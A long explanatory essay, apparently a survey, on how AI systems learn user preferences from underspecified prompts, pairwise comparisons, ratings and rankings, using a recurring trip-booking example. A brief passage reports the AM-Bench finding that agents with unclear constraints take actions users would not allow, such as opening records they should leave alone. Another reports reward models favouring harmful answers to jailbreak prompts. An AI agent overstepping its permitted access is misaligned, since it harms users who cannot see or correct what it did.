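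A harder case is a request that makes sense only once the user has given all its parts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. One instruction was a maths problem about a boy making snowballs. In the conversational version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he's ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 an hour, he needs 60, and two melt every 15 minutes. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

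Laban and Hayashi ran 600 instructions of this kind on 15 models, covering programming, database queries, calls to software tools, maths, captions for tables and summaries. Performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. To check that cutting up and rewording the instructions hadn't damaged them, Laban and Hayashi also gave the models all the pieces together as a bulleted list. Performance was then 95.1% of the original level, so the loss came almost entirely from spreading the information over several turns. The rewording affected the weakest models most and had little effect on stronger ones, which suggests that exact phrasing, Subramonyam and colleagues' instruction gap, matters less as models improve.

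The models could still do the tasks, but less reliably. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. The score in the best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often proposed a full answer too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then kept to that answer as new information came in. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between. Suppose the traveller first asks for a cheap trip and mentions her appointment three messages later. By then the assistant may have built an itinerary around D, with a hotel near the late-night station, and may try to repair that plan when it should start again.

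Repeating the information recovered only part of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 with the pieces spread out. When the simulated user restated everything at the end, the score rose to 76.6. Users can therefore get better results by starting a new chat with the complete request once they know what it is.

Laban and Hayashi consider their estimate conservative because the simulated user always supplies everything the model needs and stays on the subject. It may not be, because the simulated user is designed to reveal the next piece of information, not to point out mistakes, whereas a real traveller who saw a 21:00 arrival would probably object. The newest models in the test, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025, so the 39% figure may not hold for current assistants.

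Later work suggests that the problem is partly a matter of training. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to a mismatch between what users intend and what models take them to mean, rather than simply to unreliable models. They report that their method for closing this gap significantly reduces the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way to train models to wait until they have enough information, then answer as they would have answered the complete request. This raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on the conversational version of the tasks. The test sets contain only about 100 instructions per task, but such a large gain from training on the model's own single-turn answers is hard to reconcile with a basic lack of ability.

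### When a default is good enough

These omissions matter less when models can guess what users leave out, and they often can. Yang and colleagues put together 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, one of which was giving travel advice. Each prompt stated only ten of a task's requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement in more than 98% of their answers. For requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, the figure was 70.7%. Many instructions that developers had written into real prompts were also unnecessary, because the models would have done the same thing without them.

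One can reasonably argue that incomplete prompts are nothing to worry about. Users can put almost any preference into words if they take the trouble, a follow-up message takes little effort, and better models need less explanation. Of the three models in the main comparison, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed the most, and current models may well guess more. Yang and colleagues think the problem is less serious for ordinary users than for developers, because a user needs only one satisfactory answer while a developer's prompt has to work for everyone. Their percentages describe a list that language models helped compile, not the wishes of actual users, so they don't show how often a short prompt is good enough.

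The trip example shows where this optimism is justified. Suppose the traveller mentions her deadline but not how she weighs time against money. B is the best trip for any r below 2.5, so the assistant can make a poor guess at r and still book the right one. Now suppose she describes her trade-off exactly but forgets the deadline. D is both cheaper and faster than B, so it beats B whatever the assistant assumes about price and time. To find out about the appointment, the assistant needs to check her calendar or ask her.

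Yang and colleagues found the same pattern. The share of requirements that models guessed reliably fell to 22.9% for those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. Defaults work best for things that nearly everyone wants nearly all the time, and fail when the right answer depends on circumstances the model doesn't know or consider. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of whether agents meet requirements that users expect but never state, gives the example of someone who asks for Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Silencing every call does what she asked, but she may still need emergency contacts to get through.

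Defaults also fail people with unusual preferences. A sensible assistant might see that C takes 22 hours and suggest B, even though the user asked for the cheapest trip. That would please our traveller, but a student with r above 8 wants C and would have to argue for it. Defaults can change without notice, too. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48% less likely to write skimmable answers in Yang and colleagues' tests. Across the model updates they examined, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A user who has always got short paragraphs may not realise she needs to ask for them.

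A wrong guess matters more when the system acts on it. After a bad answer in a chat, the user can send another message, but if an agent buys the wrong non-refundable ticket, she loses the fare. In *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), agents had to find books that met a set of requirements. They succeeded 97.5% of the time when the requirements were given up front, 75.6% on mixed tasks and 28.3% when the requirements were hidden. On complex tasks with hidden requirements, the rate was 16.3%. Part of that drop is unavoidable because nobody can satisfy a requirement they have no way of knowing, but an agent can ask the user what else she wants.

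*AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, found that agents rarely asked for clarification when the constraints were unclear. It also found that unclear goals make agents less likely to finish the job, while unclear constraints make them more likely to do something the user would not have allowed. A user notices an unfinished job but may never learn that an agent opened records it should have left alone. Based on these findings, *AM-Bench* advises users to state limits before they hand over a task, including which data the agent may read and which changes need approval. The study didn't test whether this advice helps.

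### Instructions and descriptions

Since no prompt can contain everything, users have to decide what to put in. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguish two kinds of statement. An *instruction* names an action, such as "book B". A *description* gives information about what is valuable, such as "I hate long journeys". Which is more useful depends on how many decisions the listener will make before the speaker can say anything else. Sumers and colleagues call this number the horizon, H, and use it to measure the agent's autonomy. The value of a statement, averaged over those decisions, is

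value = (1/H) × value now + (1 − 1/H) × expected value in future decisions.

If the traveller gives the instruction "book B", she gets a utility of −21. If she instead gives the description "I hate long journeys", the assistant picks one of the two nine-hour trips that arrive in time, B or E, for an average of −22, out of four that do. The instruction is therefore better tonight. But suppose the assistant will also book later trips without consulting her, and that these have the same prices and travel times but different operators. "Book B" then no longer refers to anything, so an assistant that takes it literally picks at random, for an average of −23.5, while the description still yields −22. The instruction averages −22.25 over two bookings, slightly worse than the description, and about −22.9 over four.

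Sumers and colleagues tested this idea with a game in which a mushroom's colour and pattern determined its value. Participants advised tourists who would visit one, two or four patches of mushrooms, of which only the first was visible. Participants could give an instruction, recommending a particular mushroom, or a description, stating what a feature was worth, as in "spotted mushrooms are worth +1". The 99 participants in the analysis gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more, as the theory predicts.

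A listener can also learn from the speaker's decision to use one kind or the other. A literal listener who hears "take the spotted red one" learns nothing about other mushrooms. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that infers from the speaker's words what she values and how far ahead she is thinking. Using the participants' advice, it earned an average of 0.94 points in new patches, compared with 0.79 for the literal listener. Most of the improvement came from instructions. Likewise, an assistant told to "book B" could learn what it would from seeing the traveller pick B over A.

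The game was much simpler than a real request. Participants could make only one statement, picked from a menu, and both sides knew exactly what it meant. Real descriptions are vaguer and can apply too widely. "I hate long journeys" may be true of work trips but not of a holiday by train. Descriptions of taste also don't replace limits, so an assistant that books on its own needs to know both what she values and when she has to be there. If D is on the list and the assistant knows only that she hates long journeys, it will book D, because at eight hours it is the shortest trip.

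## What does a choice between two answers record, and what does it lose?

A traveller who can't explain how she weighs money against time can usually say which of two trips she would rather take. Developers collect such choices in large numbers, and Shi's six interfaces convert even rankings and group judgments into pairwise choices. A stored comparison typically contains the prompt, the two answers and which one was chosen. To infer a person's preferences from these records, a system needs a model of how people choose.

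### From choices to scores

The standard model is the choice formula from the first section, applied to two options. If the traveller chooses between A and B, then

P(B over A) = exp(β × utility of B) / [exp(β × utility of A) + exp(β × utility of B)].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × utility of B) gives

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of B − utility of A))).

In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is 50% when their utilities are equal, 73% when A's utility is higher by 1, and 99.9% when it is higher by 7.

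A reward model has to learn the utilities. It gives each answer a score, and the formula turns the two scores into a probability for the person's label. The penalty for the pair is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.31 if the winner is ahead by 1 and 1.31 if the winner is behind by 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over all pairs, usually by raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's. The adjustment is largest when the model gave the label a low probability.

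Suppose the assistant's reward model scores options only on price and hours, so it has just one number to learn, r, the number of hours that €100 is worth to the traveller. She picks B over A. B costs €200 more and saves five hours, so this is the right choice only if r is below 2.5. She then picks A over E, which would save the same five hours for €300 more, so this is the right choice only if r is above 1.67. The two labels therefore place r between 1.67 and 2.5. The total penalty is 2.18 at r = 1, 0.63 at r = 2 and 1.33 at r = 3. It is lowest at about 2.1, close to the true value of 2, which the traveller could not have told the assistant.

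The estimate also depended on luck, because with β = 1 she gives each of these labels 73% of the time, and so gives both only 53% of the time. If she had mistakenly picked A over B, both labels would have pushed the estimate of r up without limit. Developers therefore need many labels, and often add a penalty for extreme scores.

### How much better the winner is

If the traveller also picks B over C, the assistant stores the same kind of label as for B over A. But B beats A by 1 and C by 7, so the model gives these choices probabilities of 0.73 and 0.999. The assistant can't tell from the two labels alone that A is a decent second choice and C is a terrible one. If B sells out, the assistant has no reason to book A instead of C.

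Asking her many times would reveal the difference. Over 100 choices between A and B, she would pick A about 27 times. The natural logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27, is about 1, which is the gap between A and B. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes the general result. Because each gap corresponds to exactly one probability, someone who knew all of a person's choice probabilities could work out the difference in utility between any two courses of action. This requires the formula to be correct, β to be known and the person to be able to see everything relevant to the choice.

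The information about how strongly the traveller prefers B comes from her mistakes. If she made none, she would pick B over A and B over C every time, however slight her preference. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows why this can matter. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who always chooses correctly prefers winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing, whether the prize is 1 or 1,000. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10, and choices between the certain outcomes can't show whether it is.

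Mistakes are also an unreliable measure. The traveller would remember her earlier answers, and because she picks C over B only about once in 1,100 choices, measuring that gap would take thousands of questions. More basically, people make few mistakes when a comparison is easy, even if little is at stake. Suppose the assistant shows her trip A next to the same trip for €1 less. The utilities differ by 0.02, so the formula predicts that she will pick the cheaper one 50.5% of the time. She would actually pick it every time, and a system that used the formula would infer that the euro mattered enormously to her.

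Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make this objection with two corrections to a model's answers, one to an obvious spelling error and the other to dangerous medical advice. People would prefer the corrected answer nearly every time in both cases, so how often they choose it can't show which correction matters more. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one judgment per pair, which leaves no frequency to measure. A reward model can still learn something about strength by combining different pairs. If 22-hour trips keep losing, even to mediocre alternatives, their scores will fall. But this works only to the extent that the same qualities matter in the same way across pairs.

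### Ties and trips she can't compare

A tie can be more informative than a win, which sets only an upper or a lower limit on r. A traveller with r = 2.5 would find A and B equally good, and if she said so, the assistant would know r exactly. In practice, people also call two options equal when the difference is too small to bother about, so a tie would narrow r to a range around 2.5, with both an upper and a lower limit.

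Many datasets don't record when people find two answers equally good. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) asked people to compare screen designs and deliberately left out a neutral option. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) removed tied votes before analysing the data. Both had practical reasons, but when people have to choose between options they like equally, their choice is arbitrary and still looks like a preference in the data. A simple alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each side.

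Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equal. Suppose a user has two drafts of a toast, one funny and one moving. If she likes them equally, a slightly better joke should make her choose the funny one. If she can't compare them, she may still be unable to choose after the improvement. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so counting half a win for each draft would also be wrong. The oldest of Shi's interfaces had a separate key for "can't tell", which at least separates these cases from ties.

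### Why she chose it

Suppose the traveller picks A over D, which is cheaper and quicker but arrives too late. An assistant that ignores arrival times has to treat this choice as a mistake, as with B and D in the first section.

This can spoil what it learned from her other choices. With r fixed at 2, the value of β that best fits the three labels "B over A", "A over E" and "A over D" is zero, which would mean she chooses at random. All three choices were sensible, but adding the third leads it to treat the first two as random too.

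An assistant that takes arrival times into account would do better, but one label would still fit several explanations. The traveller might have a deadline between 16:00 and 21:00, mildly dislike arriving late, or distrust the company that runs D. Further comparisons could distinguish these, if the assistant offers the right ones.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tried to recover such reasons after the fact. They took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and asked GPT-4o to suggest why each person had preferred the winner. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons. When they grouped similar reasons, 21 categories, such as clarity and accuracy, covered more than 89% of them. They then showed 50 people some of the winning answers and asked why someone might have preferred them. The respondents selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. However,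 they were also guessing about other people's choices, so this shows that the reasons were plausible, not that they were the real reasons. The traveller's assistant could plausibly guess that she picked A over D because she prefers to travel slowly.

It's more reliable to ask people why they chose an answer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) criticises earlier datasets for relying too heavily on comparisons without ratings or explanations. PRISM surveyed 1,500 people and recorded their conversations with language models. As *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) describes, participants rated their favourite among the first answers on seven attributes, then separately rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it. The second rating is needed because an answer can be very polite without being chosen for its politeness.

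Even a true reason for a choice covers only what differed between the options. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in annotators' reasons for judging particular answers and in PRISM participants' general descriptions of how an AI should behave. Words about tone appeared in 3.6% of the reasons and 25.5% of the descriptions, while words about directness appeared in 14.2% of the reasons and 8.3% of the descriptions. The texts came from different people doing different tasks, and keyword counts are crude. One plausible explanation is that people care about tone but rarely see two answers that differ much in it. Likewise, we can't infer the traveller's deadline from her choice between A and B, because both trips meet it.

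### When the preference applies

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 of PRISM's written descriptions, from people in 75 countries. They found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do "by default" and what it should do "if requested". For example, someone might want an assistant to be formal by default but willing to joke on request. If that person chooses a formal answer over a joking one, the choice doesn't record that they want formality only as a default, or that they would want jokes if they asked for them.

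The survey question partly invited this by asking participants to describe any changes they wanted in different contexts, such as professional help and storytelling, so the result doesn't show how often people would mention conditions unprompted. The answers were also hard to interpret. Two people who independently coded a sample for the values expressed reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the broad finding is easy to believe, since most people want different things from a lawyer's letter and a birthday card.

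A single binary comparison can't capture these distinctions, but a large set can capture some of them, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's conclusion that binary comparisons can't is too strong. The reward model's input includes the prompt, so if formal answers win after ordinary requests and funny ones win after requests for jokes, the model can learn the difference. It can't do this when the condition appears nowhere in the data, as when the traveller's employer pays for some trips and she never says which.

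### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such a condition *hidden context*, its term for anything that affects a person's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. Much of the paper concerns differences between people, but the same problem can arise for one person whose circumstances vary.

Suppose the traveller has an evening appointment on 20% of her trips. D is worth −100 to her on those trips and is her favourite on the rest. She always chooses correctly between A, B and D, but the assistant stores only the winners and has no record of which trips included an appointment.

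| Trip | Utility without appointment (80%) | Utility with appointment (20%) | Average utility | How often it beats another trip | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −22 | −22 | −22 | 10% | −1.9 |
| B | −21 | −21 | −21 | 60% | 0 |
| D | −15 | −100 | −32 | 80% | 0.7 |

An assistant that has to book without knowing about her appointments should choose the trip with the highest average utility, which is B. But the Bradley–Terry model gives the highest score to D, which has the lowest average utility of the three, because D wins 80% of its comparisons and the labels don't record how badly it loses the rest.

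The fifth column is the *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. It is a candidate's average probability of beating each of the others, here averaged over her trips with and without appointments. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks candidates by Borda count. In outline, the fit has the lowest penalty when each candidate's predicted wins match its wins in the data. If the fit predicted too few wins for D, raising D's score would reduce the penalty. Since a candidate with a higher score always has more predicted wins in total, the candidates with the most actual wins must get the highest scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the candidates, and a reward model that can give any candidate any score.

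The ranking therefore depends on which other trips are on the list. If the assistant adds C and E, B beats three trips every time and beats D 20% of the time, so B and D tie at 80%. One more punctual trip that she likes less than B would put B ahead, without any change in her preferences between B and D.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted order matches the order by average utility if the hidden context adds independent random variation to every candidate, with the same distribution and no unusual features. The appointment breaks this condition because it affects only D.

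A better fitting method would not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank the options correctly by average utility. For example, if missing the appointment made D worth −30 instead of −100, the traveller would give the same labels, since D would still lose to A and B whenever she had an appointment. But D's average would rise to −18, making it the right trip to book.

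They also looked for the effect in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, where annotators picked the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful one in the other. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given which question the annotator was answering. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of them, the one trained only on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined one for 25.1%. Almost any compromise between the two halves would give a figure in between, so this doesn't confirm the Borda result in particular. It does show that mixing the two questions under one label made the reward model favor harmful answers more often than training on harmlessness alone did.

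Their partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests something is missing from the data. When they judged answers by the bottom of the range, one version of this model preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of jailbreaks, down from 32.1%, and was no worse at judging helpfulness. In the trip example, D would have a wide range, which could lead the assistant to avoid D or ask a question. But the assistant couldn't learn from the range that it should ask about an appointment.

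### Can comparisons identify the best model?

Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparisons fail even without hidden context. They distinguish *ordinal* data, which records only which answer is better, from *cardinal* data, which also records by how much. They prove that no training method that uses only ordinal data can always find the model a person would most prefer.

To prove this, suppose two models differ on only two prompts. Model 1 plans the better trip and model 2 writes the better thank-you note. The traveller and her colleague agree on which trip and which note are better, so they give the same labels. But the traveller cares more about trips and would rather have model 1, while her colleague cares more about notes and would rather have model 2. A method that uses only the labels must select the same model for both of them, so it will be wrong for one.

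The proof is correct, but it allows only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If the traveller could choose between "good trip, clumsy note" and "bad trip, graceful note", one ordinal judgment would be enough. The theorem therefore shows only that separate choices about each prompt are too weak, not that choices in general are. Comparing whole models is slow, though. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that someone could need weeks to decide which of two assistants she prefers.

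The theorem also matters only when improving one answer makes another worse. If one model gave the best answer to every prompt, the labels would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in 100 examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For 27% of the examples, the penalty was higher than before training. A higher penalty doesn't always mean a worse answer, but trade-offs clearly occur.

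The theorem is also limited to the worst case. It shows that some preferences will make any ordinal method fail, not that most people's preferences will. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's experiments, annotators judged answers to three prompts on which two models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the ordinal labels favoured the model they preferred in 83% of 401 cases. Labels that also recorded how much the annotator would pay for the better answer raised this to 90%. With only three prompts, an overall judgment is easy to make and there is little room for error in the labels, so the figures may not hold for a whole assistant.

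The proof also assumes that people can compare any two models and that their labels contain no useful noise. If the Bradley–Terry model were accurate, repeated choices would reveal how much each improvement was worth, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Whitfill and Slocum's medical example is a good reason to doubt that the model is accurate. Their other reason, that the amounts people would pay don't follow the bell-like curve they think the model implies, is weaker because the model describes only the noise in choices between a given pair of answers. It doesn't specify how the gaps in value should vary from one pair to another, so a mismatch there isn't evidence against it.

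*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses voting theory to reach a similar result. Training only on comparisons can produce a much worse model than necessary, even with unlimited data and computing power and with new comparisons collected during training. The result assumes noiseless labels, which removes the mistakes that could have revealed how strong the preferences were.

The traveller can still use comparisons to choose tonight's trip. The assistant needs only the order of five candidates to pick the best one for a single request. It also needs to know how strong her preferences are when it has to trade one request against another, take a risk on her behalf or book without knowing her circumstances.

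### What comparisons do well

Comparisons remain popular partly because they are easy to make. Peng and colleagues chose them because earlier research found that they take less effort than ratings and can reveal preferences that people struggle to put into words. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, choices predicted later decisions slightly better than prompts did, which is consistent with that research.

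Peng and colleagues' own results support this for visual taste. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of app screens and often disagreed. Thirteen of them later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. They could change their choices but kept 92.7% of them, so the disagreements don't look like random mistakes. However, they could see their earlier choices, which probably encouraged consistency.

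The researchers then asked 12 new users to make eight comparisons each and used the answers to select screens for them. The new users preferred these screens to ones made from their own written preferences. Eight comparisons can convey at most eight bits, far too little to describe someone's taste in design from scratch. But the system only had to estimate which mixture of the 20 earlier participants each new user resembled, and it took the rest from those participants' 12,000 judgments. The test was small, but it shows how a few choices can help a lot when the system already has a lot of data on how people differ.

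*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down a person's preferences further than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. The trip example shows why. If the traveller demonstrates her preferences by booking B, the assistant learns that B beats A, C and E, so r must be below 2.5, but it learns nothing about how she ranks the trips she didn't take. Comparisons can also establish that A beats E, so r must be above 1.67. Jeon and colleagues describe each comparison as cutting the space of possible preferences in two, and comparisons can make cuts that a demonstration can't.

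The result holds only under strict conditions. Utility must be a weighted sum of known features, such as price and hours. The person must never make a mistake, must answer as many questions as necessary and must be able to compare any two courses of action, including ones with different starting points. The proofs also concern a single environment, which may lack the options needed to learn everything. If every trip took nine hours, no number of comparisons would reveal r. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that such ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining possibilities lead to the same decision.

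Comparisons lose this advantage when there are only a few questions. In a simple grid world with five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most. A demonstration, such as booking a trip, gives as much information as several comparisons because it ranks the chosen option above all the alternatives at once. Randomly chosen comparisons can also be useless. In a second test world, which contained lava, emergency stops worked better than random comparisons because people stopped the agent just before it reached the lava. Most random pairs of routes didn't differ in whether they touched it.

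The no-mistakes condition is especially hard to meet because sensible choices can break it too. If the traveller picks A over D to keep her appointment, an assistant that considers only price and hours will find no value of r that fits both this choice and her choice of A over E.

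## Do ratings and rankings recover what pairwise choices lose?

A choice between two trips leaves out how much better the winner is. The traveller could instead rank all the trips that arrive in time, or rate each of them from 1 to 5.

| Trip | Utility | Place in ranking | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | −21 | 1 | 4 |
| A | −22 | 2 | 4 |
| E | −23 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −28 | 4 | 2 |

The ranking gives the order but not the gaps between neighbouring options, which are 1, 1 and 5. The ratings show that C is much worse than the rest but lose the order of the other three. If B sells out, an assistant with the ranking books A, while one with the ratings has to guess between A and E. If only C is left, only the assistant with the ratings has reason to ask her before booking. A scale from 1 to 100 could record both the order and the gaps, provided she can reliably tell an 81 from an 82. Neither rankings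 nor ratings record her reasons or the circumstances in which her preferences hold.

The assistant can learn more from the ranking if it knows which qualities matter. If only price and hours count, this order again puts r between 1.67 and 2.5. For every r in that range, C trails E by at least 3, while the other two gaps are at most 2.5, so the assistant can infer that C is far behind. It can't infer the gaps between four ranked drafts of a retirement toast unless it has already learned what makes a toast good.

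### Turning rankings into pairs

Rankings became part of language model training as a quick way to collect pairs, and Shi notes that InstructGPT's annotators produced comparison data faster this way. But many of the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers follow from the others, since anyone who ranks B above A and A above E has also ranked B above E. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking contains at most 18.5 bits, whereas 36 unrelated yes-or-no judgments could contain 36 bits.

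Mistakes multiply in the same way. If an annotator skims the best of nine answers and ranks it last, that one mistake creates eight wrong pairs. The pairs also don't show how strong each preference is. Counting places in the ranking wouldn't help much, because C is one place below E, just as E is one place below A.

### What goes wrong with ratings

Ratings need a different training method. Metz and colleagues train a reward model to predict the rating itself, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. If the traveller rates a trip 4, the penalty is 1 for a prediction of 3 and 4 for a prediction of 2. This method assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and that a 4 means the same thing every time.

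People use scales differently, so a colleague with exactly the traveller's preferences might rate the same trips 3, 3, 3 and 1. A developer can correct for this by subtracting each person's average, but then someone who happened to see only good trips will look like a generous rater. An assistant that learns from one user avoids the problem only if her standard stays fixed. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that ratings drift as people reinterpret the scale, and that earlier items act as anchors for later ones. The traveller might give A a 5 if she sees C first, but a 3 if she sees B first.

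In two sets of ratings of machine-written text, scores clustered near the top of the scale rather than the middle. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to rate answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, from 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and many got a 7. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that in SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by people on a five-point scale, 89% of the ratings for consistency and 88% of those for fluency were 5s. A five-point rating can carry up to 2.3 bits of information, but with that distribution a consistency rating carries only about 0.6. Ratings for coherence were more spread out and carry about 2.1. The high scores may well be accurate, since most of the summaries could have been fluent, but they can't help a developer choose between two fluent summaries.

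### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal and colleagues also had people compare the answers in pairs, separately from the ratings, with "equal" as a third option. They call these judgments rankings, although each one covers only two answers. They then worked out which answer the ratings favoured in each of 500 pairs and checked it against the comparison.

| Ratings and comparison | Share of pairs |
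|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings pick a winner, comparison ties | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two methods therefore disagreed in about 59% of cases, which Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem. But most of these disagreements involve a tie, and those in the second row need not be inconsistent. The traveller rates A and B both 4 and still prefers B, because the scale is too coarse to show the difference. The last row is more worrying, because the methods picked different winners in about a third of the cases where both picked one.

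Some of this disagreement would have occurred without a change of format, because people also disagree when they do the same task. Bansal and colleagues tested this for comparisons by checking one annotator against the majority of three others, with half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table in the same way gives nearly the same agreement between ratings and comparisons, 63%. The check is rough, but it suggests that the 59% reflects how close the answers were more than the difference between the two formats. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), in which people compared research ideas produced by AI systems, found a similar pattern within a single format. Two human annotators gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time but contradicted each other outright in only 10% of cases.

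The format can still change what people pay attention to. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who gave ratings marked the denser answer down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

The choice between ratings and comparisons also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People then judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In direct comparisons, ordinary Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the ratings model 39.2%, and those picked by the comparison model 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model improved on ordinary Alpaca by 5 points and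 the comparison model by 4.3, so the comparison model's advantage disappeared. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and testing may therefore overestimate how much the model has improved.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They measured how well experts agreed with one another under each format, which differs from what Bansal and colleagues counted. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, five experts for each of three types of painting. Each expert both rated and compared the same paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Agreement on the order, measured by Kendall's W (0 is none, 1 is perfect), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of quality and type of painting.

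Comparisons took far more work, however, as each expert made 3,060 of them and gave only 250 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal, but part of that advantage may still come from the five-point scale, which forces an expert to give many of the 50 paintings the same score. Unlike ratings, comparisons between landscapes don't show whether any of them is good, or how they rank against figure paintings. Zhao and colleagues fixed the scale with the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and used the comparisons to order the rest.

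*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applies a similar check to language models that act as judges, treating consistency between a judge's scores and its pairwise choices as part of its reliability. This is reasonable when the scores favor one answer and the pairwise choice favors the other, but a judge that gives two answers the same score and then prefers one may be right both times.

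### Interfaces that record order and distance

An interface could let the traveller put B, A and E near the top of a scale, in that order, and C near the bottom. Ou and colleagues tested this kind of hybrid against five other designs. Participants gave feedback to a program that adjusted either the summary of a news article or the colours of a photo, then showed them new results. They used one of six interfaces:

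- a slider for rating one result
- a choice between two results, with ties allowed
- a separate slider for each of several results
- a ranking without ties
- a ranking with ties
- the hybrid, a ranking in which people place results in slots that run from "terrible" to "excellent" and can leave gaps.

All six also had an "I don't know" option. The analysis covers 360 people, with 30 for each combination of interface and task.

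People took longer over each result with the single slider than with pairwise choices, and went through more rounds before they stopped. Showing several results at once made each round longer, but people spent less time per result with several sliders than with one. People who had to rank summaries without ties chose "I don't know" more often than those who could leave ties. Some of them presumably knew that they liked two summaries equally, so removing the tie option mixes indifference with uncertainty.

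Ou and colleagues conclude that the hybrid performed best in both tasks, but their figures support this only for photos. In that task, the program's estimate of how much people liked the results was higher with the hybrid than with pairwise choices or either of the other rankings. For summaries, the hybrid scored no higher than the other two rankings and lower than pairwise choices. These estimates are also a weak measure, because they come from the feedback that the interfaces are supposed to improve. When asked directly, people were about equally satisfied with the hybrid and with pairwise choices in both tasks. Ou and colleagues wrote the paper in 2022 and published it in 2026, so the summaries came from an old model, but people probably still use sliders the same way.

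### Comparing groups

Another way to get more from each judgment is to compare whole groups. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), ten people with experience in reinforcement learning trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. Each spent 21 minutes comparing single video clips and 21 minutes using an interface that arranges clips by similarity and lets the user compare two groups at a time.

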